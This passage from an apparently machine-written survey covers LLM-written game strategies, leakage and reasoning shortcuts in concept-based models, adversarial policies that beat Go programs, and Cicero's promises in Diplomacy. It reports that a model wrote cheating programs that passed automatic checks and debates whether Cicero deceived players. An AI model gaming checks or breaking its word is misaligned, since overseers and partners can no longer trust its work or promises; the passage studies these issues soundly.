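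The cooperative and neutral programs usually began by cooperating and then followed something close to tit-for-tat. Many of Claude's programs also compared the two players' running totals, which is a simple judge based on payoffs, as in CCC. In matches of 1,000 rounds, Claude's cooperative programs earned an average of 2.99 points a round against one another. When every move had a 10% chance of flipping, their average fell to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two strict tit-for-tat players would earn. The average for GPT-4o's cooperative programs fell only from 3.00 to 2.62.

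The wording of the prompt also affected the results here. In one version, the model planned for a situation such as a trade negotiation before learning the rules of the game, and Claude's cooperative programs earned 2.51 points under the same noise. The wording could affect the strategy only while the model was writing it, so anyone could then run the finished program with simulated noise and find the weakness before using it.

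### How the programs recognise defection

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with newer models and larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies in three games with up to 256 players, which produced 9,216 programs. Half of the prompts used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and the other half used words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic".

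None of the printed programs calls a learned component. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rules of the game already define which moves count as cooperation, and each program receives the number of opponents who cooperated in each earlier round. The program still has to set how many cooperators are enough for it to cooperate, and the models chose different thresholds. In a four-player public goods game, the programs Gemini wrote for cooperative prompts were on average closest to cooperating only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round. The other two models' programs were closest to requiring only one.

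Willis and colleagues print a typical program for each model and attitude. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative program cooperates if at least half of the players, itself included, cooperated in the last round. Its description includes the phrase "keep defecting until cooperation recovers", but in a group of four copies, once fewer than two cooperate, all four defect in every later round. Claude's program cooperates if at least two of its three opponents cooperated in the last round. If only one did, it cooperates with a probability of 70%, and if none did, 25%. After a round in which all four copies defected, there would therefore be a 68% chance that at least one cooperates in the next round.

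A reader can work out both results from the code, without a simulator or any knowledge of the model that wrote it. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the description alone would have misled the reader. Its code also contains a loop that counts consecutive bad rounds, although the decision depends only on the latest round, so even a readable program can look more complicated than the rule it applies.

Because the programs take such simple inputs, the researchers could test each one on all 5,461 possible sequences of opponents' behaviour in a seven-round game with four players. The same test would need about 370 billion sequences for the 20-round games in their other experiments.

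How the models interpreted the prompt was harder to control. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the word "collective" led all three models to write programs closer to their selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". Most programs for this game also depended more on how much of the resource remained than on what the opponents had done. A low stock doesn't show who took too much, so such a program responds to consequences, much as CCC does, and can't direct its response at a particular player.

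Even a program that counts cooperators can punish a free-rider only by withdrawing its contribution from everyone. In simulations where users copied the model and attitude of more successful users, groups of 64 ended up mostly selfish, and their totals were only 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible to the best, compared with 57% to 91% for groups of four.

### Programs for grid worlds

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python policies for ten agents in the grid worlds Gathering and Cleanup. The programs don't receive a count of cooperators, but they can read the exact positions of agents, apples and waste, and call hand-written functions for finding paths and aiming beams. After each test, the model sees its program and the results and writes a new version, three times in all.

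A program could define defection from this raw state. In Coins, one line would be enough to check whether the partner stands on a coin of the agent's colour, which counts as defection in Eccles and colleagues' hand-written score.

The programs that Gallego prints do not define defection. In Gathering, the best ones divide the map into territories, so that each agent collects the apples it can reach first. In Cleanup, they use the amount of waste to decide which agents clean. One program lets only four of the ten agents clean, and each starts once the waste exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 15% to 45% of the river depending on the agent. All ten agents run the same code, so none has to recognise a defector.

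The design also leaves little room for reciprocity. A program chooses its action from the current state alone, so it has no record of who cleaned earlier. It can still respond to what the state shows, such as how often a beam has hit an agent. Some Gathering programs use this count to flee when one more hit would remove them from play, and to chase opponents that have already taken a hit, whether or not those opponents had attacked anyone.

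Later work in the same style, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), also reports programs that coordinate through roles, territories and duties that rotate over time. A reader can check such a schedule line by line, but the coordination depends on the other agents running the same code.

Gemini's best Gathering programs earned the group an average of 4.59 points a step, compared with 0.77 for an agent that learned a table of Q values. In Cleanup, the figures were 2.75 and −0.16. The comparison doesn't include the deep networks of earlier experiments, and the programs had the advantage of seeing the exact state. In a game played from screen images, another component would first have to find the agents and the apples. If that component were a trained network, the program's definition of defection would again depend on a learned part, and an error in locating an object would become an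 error in judging the partner.

Once someone has chosen a program and saved it, its rule stays the same when the developer releases a new model. Asking the model to write another program could produce a much worse strategy, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's Gathering programs scored between 1.60 and 4.58 across repeated runs. Automatic checks don't replace reading the program, because Gallego also got Claude Opus 4.6 to write cheating programs that passed them.

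### Programs that read their partner's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and can analyse the opponent's current source code during play. Such a program can check that code for the rule that produced a defection, or for a defection planned for the last round, whereas tit-for-tat uses only the moves made so far.

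This gives the partner the clarity that Axelrod wanted, without requiring a long match. But two programs that each decide by first simulating the other would never finish. A partner learns less from reading the prompt of a language model that chooses its own moves. Even if the prompt states the rule in full, Affonso's rates suggest that models could start from very different ideas of how to apply it.

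## Evidence from other systems with written rules over learned parts

A program that reads its partner's code needs no trained judge, but few partners publish their code. Other fields also provide evidence on how well readable rules work when they depend on trained parts. Researchers have built such systems for X-rays, bird photographs, arithmetic and driving, where they know the right answer for each part and can check each part separately. Programs that play Go and Diplomacy also face opponents who benefit from their mistakes.

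### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. A neural network first scores named concepts in the input, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray. A second model, often a simple one, computes the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that this design was about as accurate as networks that go straight from the image to the answer. A reader can see which concepts led to the answer, and a doctor who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and rerun the second step.

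A component that judges defection fits this description because "the partner has defected" is a named concept, and the decision to punish follows from it by a short rule.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name and the second step uses it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. The second network should have done no better than a coin toss, but it was right 69% of the time.

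The scores are probabilities, and even those close to zero differ from image to image. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the network's dividing line between yes and no, so it also reflects the image's general appearance. If one image scores 0.1% and another 0.3%, both count as "no", but the second network can tell them apart. The first network finished training before the second began, so it was never rewarded for helping with odd and even numbers.

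Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no facts and trained models to predict whether at least two were true. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. A model that uses only two of the facts can reach at most 0.875, because it ties on the quarter of pairs where exactly one of its two facts is true in both cases and ranks the rest correctly. But a model that learned the concepts and the task together, with scores for only those two facts, reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third.

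Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect in knee X-rays. They gave each model only one of ten medical concepts and measured its typical error in predicting the arthritis grade. A predictor given the true value of the concept was off by 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. A model that learned the concept and the grade together was off by 0.44 to 0.50, so it must have used more than the concept. When they trained the two steps independently, the error rose again to 0.58 to 0.79.

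### Where a reciprocity rule could leak

In these experiments, the second step is also a trained model, and its training rewards it for using any information in the scores. A hand-written top-level rule is not trained. amTFT compares the debit with a threshold, so it cannot learn to use patterns hidden in the debit's decimals.

Leakage is a greater risk in designs that train a policy on the judge's output. In Eccles and colleagues' design, the imitators learn from the niceness network's score, so any regularity in that score can shape their behaviour, even one unrelated to kindness. The graded rule of Wang, Hao and colleagues can also leak unrelated information, although the rule itself is not trained. In Apple-Pear, for example, a player's starting position can affect the rule's result, though the rule mentions only cooperation.

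The clearest parallel in amTFT is that most of the agent's behavior depends on information that bypasses the readable rule. The judge's verdict selects one of two policies, but the selected policy sees the whole board.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest fix is to round each concept score to yes or no before the second step. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the concepts carry no information about the answer.

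amTFT's threshold does something similar at the end of the calculation, because the policies receive only a yes or a no. The running total beneath it still adds up unrounded estimates. If the agent rounded each step's estimated gain to 0 or 1 first, an overestimate of 0.02 on half the steps would no longer build up to an undeserved punishment. But a partner who really gained 0.3 on every step would also go unpunished.

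Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage completely. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) say in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that a model with yes-or-no concepts and independently trained steps has no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts together captured more about the images than one might expect. Both can be right, since the first claim is about information that training adds to the concepts, while the second is about information a set of concepts contains from the start.

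Accuracy tests can miss leakage, where a model's second step uses information in the predicted concept scores that the true concepts don't contain. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with almost identical accuracy: 99.3% and 99.5% on the concepts, and 99.0% and 99.1% on the final answer. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should do no harm. The first model's second step did as well as one trained on the true concepts, but the second model's scored 30 percentage points lower because it had learned to use the extra information in the scores.

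Parisini and colleagues therefore measure leakage directly. One of their measures is how much more information a learned concept gives about the answer than the true concept does. The other is how much more it gives about the other concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) similarly measures how much the unrounded concept scores add to a prediction that already uses the yes-or-no values. All these measures need the true concepts for a large set of cases. A designer has them for partners whose policies are known, but rarely for a new partner.

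Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a score can predict its concept well and still encode other things. They add a training term that limits each score to information about its own concept.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts don't cover everything the task requires. In its bird-species experiment, a model that used only 22 concepts, without leakage, named the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model that could also use 500 unnamed numbers computed from the picture was right 73.3% of the time and recognised the 22 concepts almost as well.

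The leaky model also seemed to use the concepts sensibly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point. The high overlap depended on an extra training objective, which rewards correct answers when every concept has its true value. Without it, the overlap fell to 2.0.

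The argument partly applies to reciprocity. If "defected" covers only part of what matters about a partner, an agent that uses extra information may treat its partners better than one that follows the rule strictly, but the written rule then explains only part of its decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts a partial explanation in exchange for accuracy, and notes that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain the task either. In bird identification, the user can compare the answer with the bird, but a partner who wants to know why an agent punished it often has only the rule to compare the punishment with.

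### Corrections that make things worse

People value concept bottlenecks partly because they can correct a wrong concept and expect a better answer. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that correcting only some of the concepts often makes predictions worse. They proved that the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage do not rule this out. Even if a model meets one condition exactly and gets arbitrarily close to meeting the other, a correction can raise its error by any amount.

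They also tested this on bird models with 50 concepts, using 512 random orders in which a person might correct the concepts one by one. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training objective, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the error slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than before any correction. A new training objective, which penalises each correction that raises the error, reduced this share to 51.4%. The increases were small: the largest averaged 0.0054 in the units of the training loss, and 0.0004 with the new objective. About 78% of species predictions were right with both objectives.

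Verghese and colleagues suggest that the second step learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and leaked information, including the errors in those scores. Correcting one score can then produce a combination that was not in the training data.

Hand-set numbers can depend on a judge's errors in a similar way. Suppose a designer raises amTFT's threshold to make up for a biased Q function, and a later version of the Q function no longer has the bias. If nobody lowers the threshold, a thief can still take as many coins as before, although a lower threshold would now work. Someone comparing the two versions of the written rule would see no difference.

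### Concept-based agents in a game of tag

Few researchers have put concept bottlenecks inside agents that deal with other agents. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a judge of a partner's intent. It uses a game of tag in which one team tries to reach a goal and the other tries to tag its members first. The defenders' network must first predict a set of concepts and then choose its action based on them. The concepts include the distance and direction of each opponent and the attackers' strategy, which can be a sweep to the left, a sweep to the right or random movement.

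In simulated games with two players a side, these defenders won 83% of the time, compared with 19% for defenders with an ordinary network. Zabounidis and colleagues then ran the same policies on real robots, which move differently from simulated ones. There the network got the strategy wrong 53% of the time, up from 7%, and the defenders won only 25% of games. When the researchers supplied the true value of every concept at every step, the win rate rose to 95%, so most of the trouble was in recognising the situation rather than deciding how to respond.

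They also corrected only some of the concepts. The win rate was 80% when they supplied only the true distances and directions, and 60% when they also supplied two more concepts but left the strategy uncorrected. They ran 20 real games per policy, so the difference may be about four games, but the results on partial correction would lead one to expect a drop.

A second version of the agent had fewer concepts and an extra channel for unnamed information. On the robots it won 10% of its games, and none after the researchers corrected its concepts. The corrections couldn't fix errors in the unnamed channel, and the agent's concepts did not include distance and direction, which mattered most.

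Zabounidis and colleagues also fixed the value of the strategy concept to test how the defenders used it. When they set it to "left", the defenders moved left. A designer could test a reciprocating agent the same way, by fixing the judge's verdict and watching how the agent acts. For amTFT, this would show what the punishing policy does, since the written rule already determines when the agent uses it.

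The results transfer only partly to reciprocity. The researchers could label the attackers' strategy correctly because they had written the attackers' behaviour themselves. A partner in Coins or Pong has no such label unless the designer also built the partner. The corrections in the robot experiment also came from an automatic procedure with access to the correct answers. A person supervising a reciprocating agent would have to know the partner's intentions better than the judge does.

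Other designs use concepts within teams with a common goal. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses learned "cooperation concepts" to divide credit for a result among team members, and *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses concepts to help agents coordinate when they have different views of a game. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) changes concept values to expose coordination failures, such as "lazy" agents that leave the work to others. Detecting a lazy teammate resembles detecting a defector, but these teams do not have to decide whether to punish that teammate.

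### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic systems join a trained network to a fixed logical rule. The network assigns labels to things in an image, and the rule computes the answer from the labels. Designers usually train the network only on whether the final answer is correct, because labelling every part of every image would take too much work.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies reasoning shortcuts, which are ways of labelling that fit the training answers as well as possible although the labels don't have their intended meaning. More training on the same kind of data doesn't remove a shortcut, since the answers are already correct.

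Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the car's network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still always stops when it should. But if the designers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on towards pedestrians, even though its rule is sensible and anyone can read it.

### A worked example with two digits

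The standard test for these systems shows a network images of two digits and trains it only on their sum. Suppose the training data contains only pairs of one even and one odd digit. The network could learn to label every even digit one too high and every odd digit one too low:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned label | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

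For 4 and 7, the network outputs 5 and 6, which the rule correctly adds to get 11. The errors cancel in all 25 possible pairs, so the system gets every training sum right even though it misreads every digit. A test on new images of the same kinds of pairs would also show 100% accuracy. The mistake appears only with other pairs or another rule. For example, the system adds 2 and 4 to get 8, and a rule that multiplies the digits would give 30 for 4 times 7.

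Marconato and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the shortcuts can be counted by counting the labellings that give the right answer for every training example. If the training data contained only the pair 3 and 4, the network could label them in eight ways, from 0 and 7 to 7 and 0, and seven of those would be wrong. With all 25 even-odd pairs, only the correct labelling and the one in the table remain, because any other shift would need a label below 0 or above 9. Adding one more kind of pair, such as 2 and 4, rules out the one in the table.

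*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rule's constraints. In a smaller example from the paper, every addition the network was trained on still holds when the labels 1 and 2 are swapped.

### Removing a shortcut

Marconato and colleagues identify four causes of shortcuts, which are the rule, the range of the training examples, the training objective and the design of the network. Each suggests a remedy, and the digits show how much the remedies differ:

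- Training on products as well as sums would remove the wrong labelling, because 5 times 6 is not 28.
- Labels for the concepts themselves would also help. In this example, one digit would be enough, since the sums determine the rest once the network has the right label for 2.
- Requiring that the labels preserve enough information to rebuild the image would not help. It forces the network to give different digits different labels, and the wrong labelling already does so.

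*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of reconstructing the input and of labelling the concepts. The rules of real systems are also harder to analyse than a sum. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an overview of the field, includes an impossibility result about bounding the risk of shortcuts and treats shortcuts as a problem for concept-based models too.

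### Shortcuts in a judge of defection

The same thing could happen to a judge trained only on the whole agent's reward. Suppose the agent plays tit-for-tat based on the judge's verdicts and trains with partners who always cooperate. A judge that always reports cooperation would earn the highest possible reward. If the designer adds partners who always defect, the judge can succeed by using any sign that separates the two groups, such as the direction in which they first move.

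amTFT and CCC avoid this particular problem because their designers defined defection by a formula and did not leave its meaning to be learned from the agent's success. Their trained parts can still estimate the formula badly. The detection network of Wang, Hao and colleagues has labels for the concept itself, which is one of the remedies above, but the labels cover only two policies. Beam firing and defecting go together in its training data for Fruit Gathering, much as pedestrians and red lights both mean "stop" in the car's.

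The digit example also shows why agreement between two agents is weak evidence that their judges are correct. Two agents with the same wrong labelling could cooperate perfectly in every training game, and a designer would see high scores and a correctly applied rule. A test with several different rules, or with defections of a kind absent from training, would be more informative. Eccles and colleagues tested the meaning of the concept directly when they checked their niceness network in Coins.

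### Positions that Go programs misjudge

Leaky concepts and shortcuts can arise without an opponent, but Go programs show what happens when someone looks for a trained part's mistakes. A strong Go program combines an explicit search, which follows possible moves and replies, with a trained network that estimates who is winning in the positions the search reaches. Anyone can read the search procedure, but its choices are only as good as the network's estimates.

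A search can even increase the effect of a network's error, because it picks the move with the highest estimate. Suppose one move leads to a position where the network estimates the program's chance of winning at 90%, although the true chance is 5%, and another leads to a position it correctly rates at 60%. The search picks the first. Searching further ahead helps only if it reaches positions that the network correctly rates as bad.

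Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that training KataGo to defend against the attack did not fully remove the weakness.

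For reciprocity, the equivalent would be a partner trained to find thefts that the judge doesn't count. Against amTFT, such a partner would look for boards where the rollouts underestimate what a theft is worth, just as a learned Q function gives wrong values for states that cooperative training never reaches. If it found one, it could steal there repeatedly, because the debit would hardly rise.

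Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent. It learned to cooperate instead of finding such thefts, but nothing in its training directed it to unusual boards. The Go result suggests that a partner trained to look for the judge's mistakes could find them.

A repeated game offers some protection that Go lacks. One misjudged position can lose a game of Go, whereas a partner must exploit a blind spot in Coins repeatedly to gain much. CCC, which counts the agent's own points, would eventually respond if the losses were large enough, but amTFT has no such check.

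The attack's transfer to other Go programs also suggests that separately trained judges may share blind spots. If they do, a partner who learns to exploit one agent may be able to exploit many.

### Cicero and promises that follow a plan

Cicero, a program from 2022, played Diplomacy with people and negotiated with them in ordinary language. A planning component chose its moves, and a trained language model wrote its messages, which were meant to match the plans. This use of a written rule differs from the ones above because it concerns the agent's own honesty, while a reciprocity rule responds to the behaviour of others.

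*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games of Diplomacy but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper lists abilities that a program would need to master the game and in which people were still ahead of AI. The first is consistency between what the program communicates and what it does.

Whether Cicero deceived people is disputed, and its design allows either answer because a message can match the program's plan when it is sent, and the plan can then change before the moves. Suppose Cicero plans to support Germany, says so, and then finds a better move after hearing from France. One can argue that it did not lie, since the message matched its plan at the time. One can also argue that Germany lost just as much as it would have from a lie, and that a program whose plans may change should not make firm promises.

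The written rules in such a design cannot ensure that the program keeps its promises, because they tie each message to the current plan and don't limit later plans. If the program changed its plan after one message in five, it would break a fifth of its promises, even though each one matched its plan when sent. The other players would need several turns to distinguish this from dishonesty, and they might not care about the difference.

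A reciprocating agent has to judge either whether its partner kept its promises or whether it meant them. An agent that compares promises with moves, as the sanctioning agents of Kramár and colleagues do, would treat every changed plan as a defection. Its judgments would be easy to check, but it would punish a sincere partner as often as a dishonest one with the same record. An agent that judged sincerity would need a trained component to infer what its partner had planned, and that inference could be checked only if the partner published its plans.
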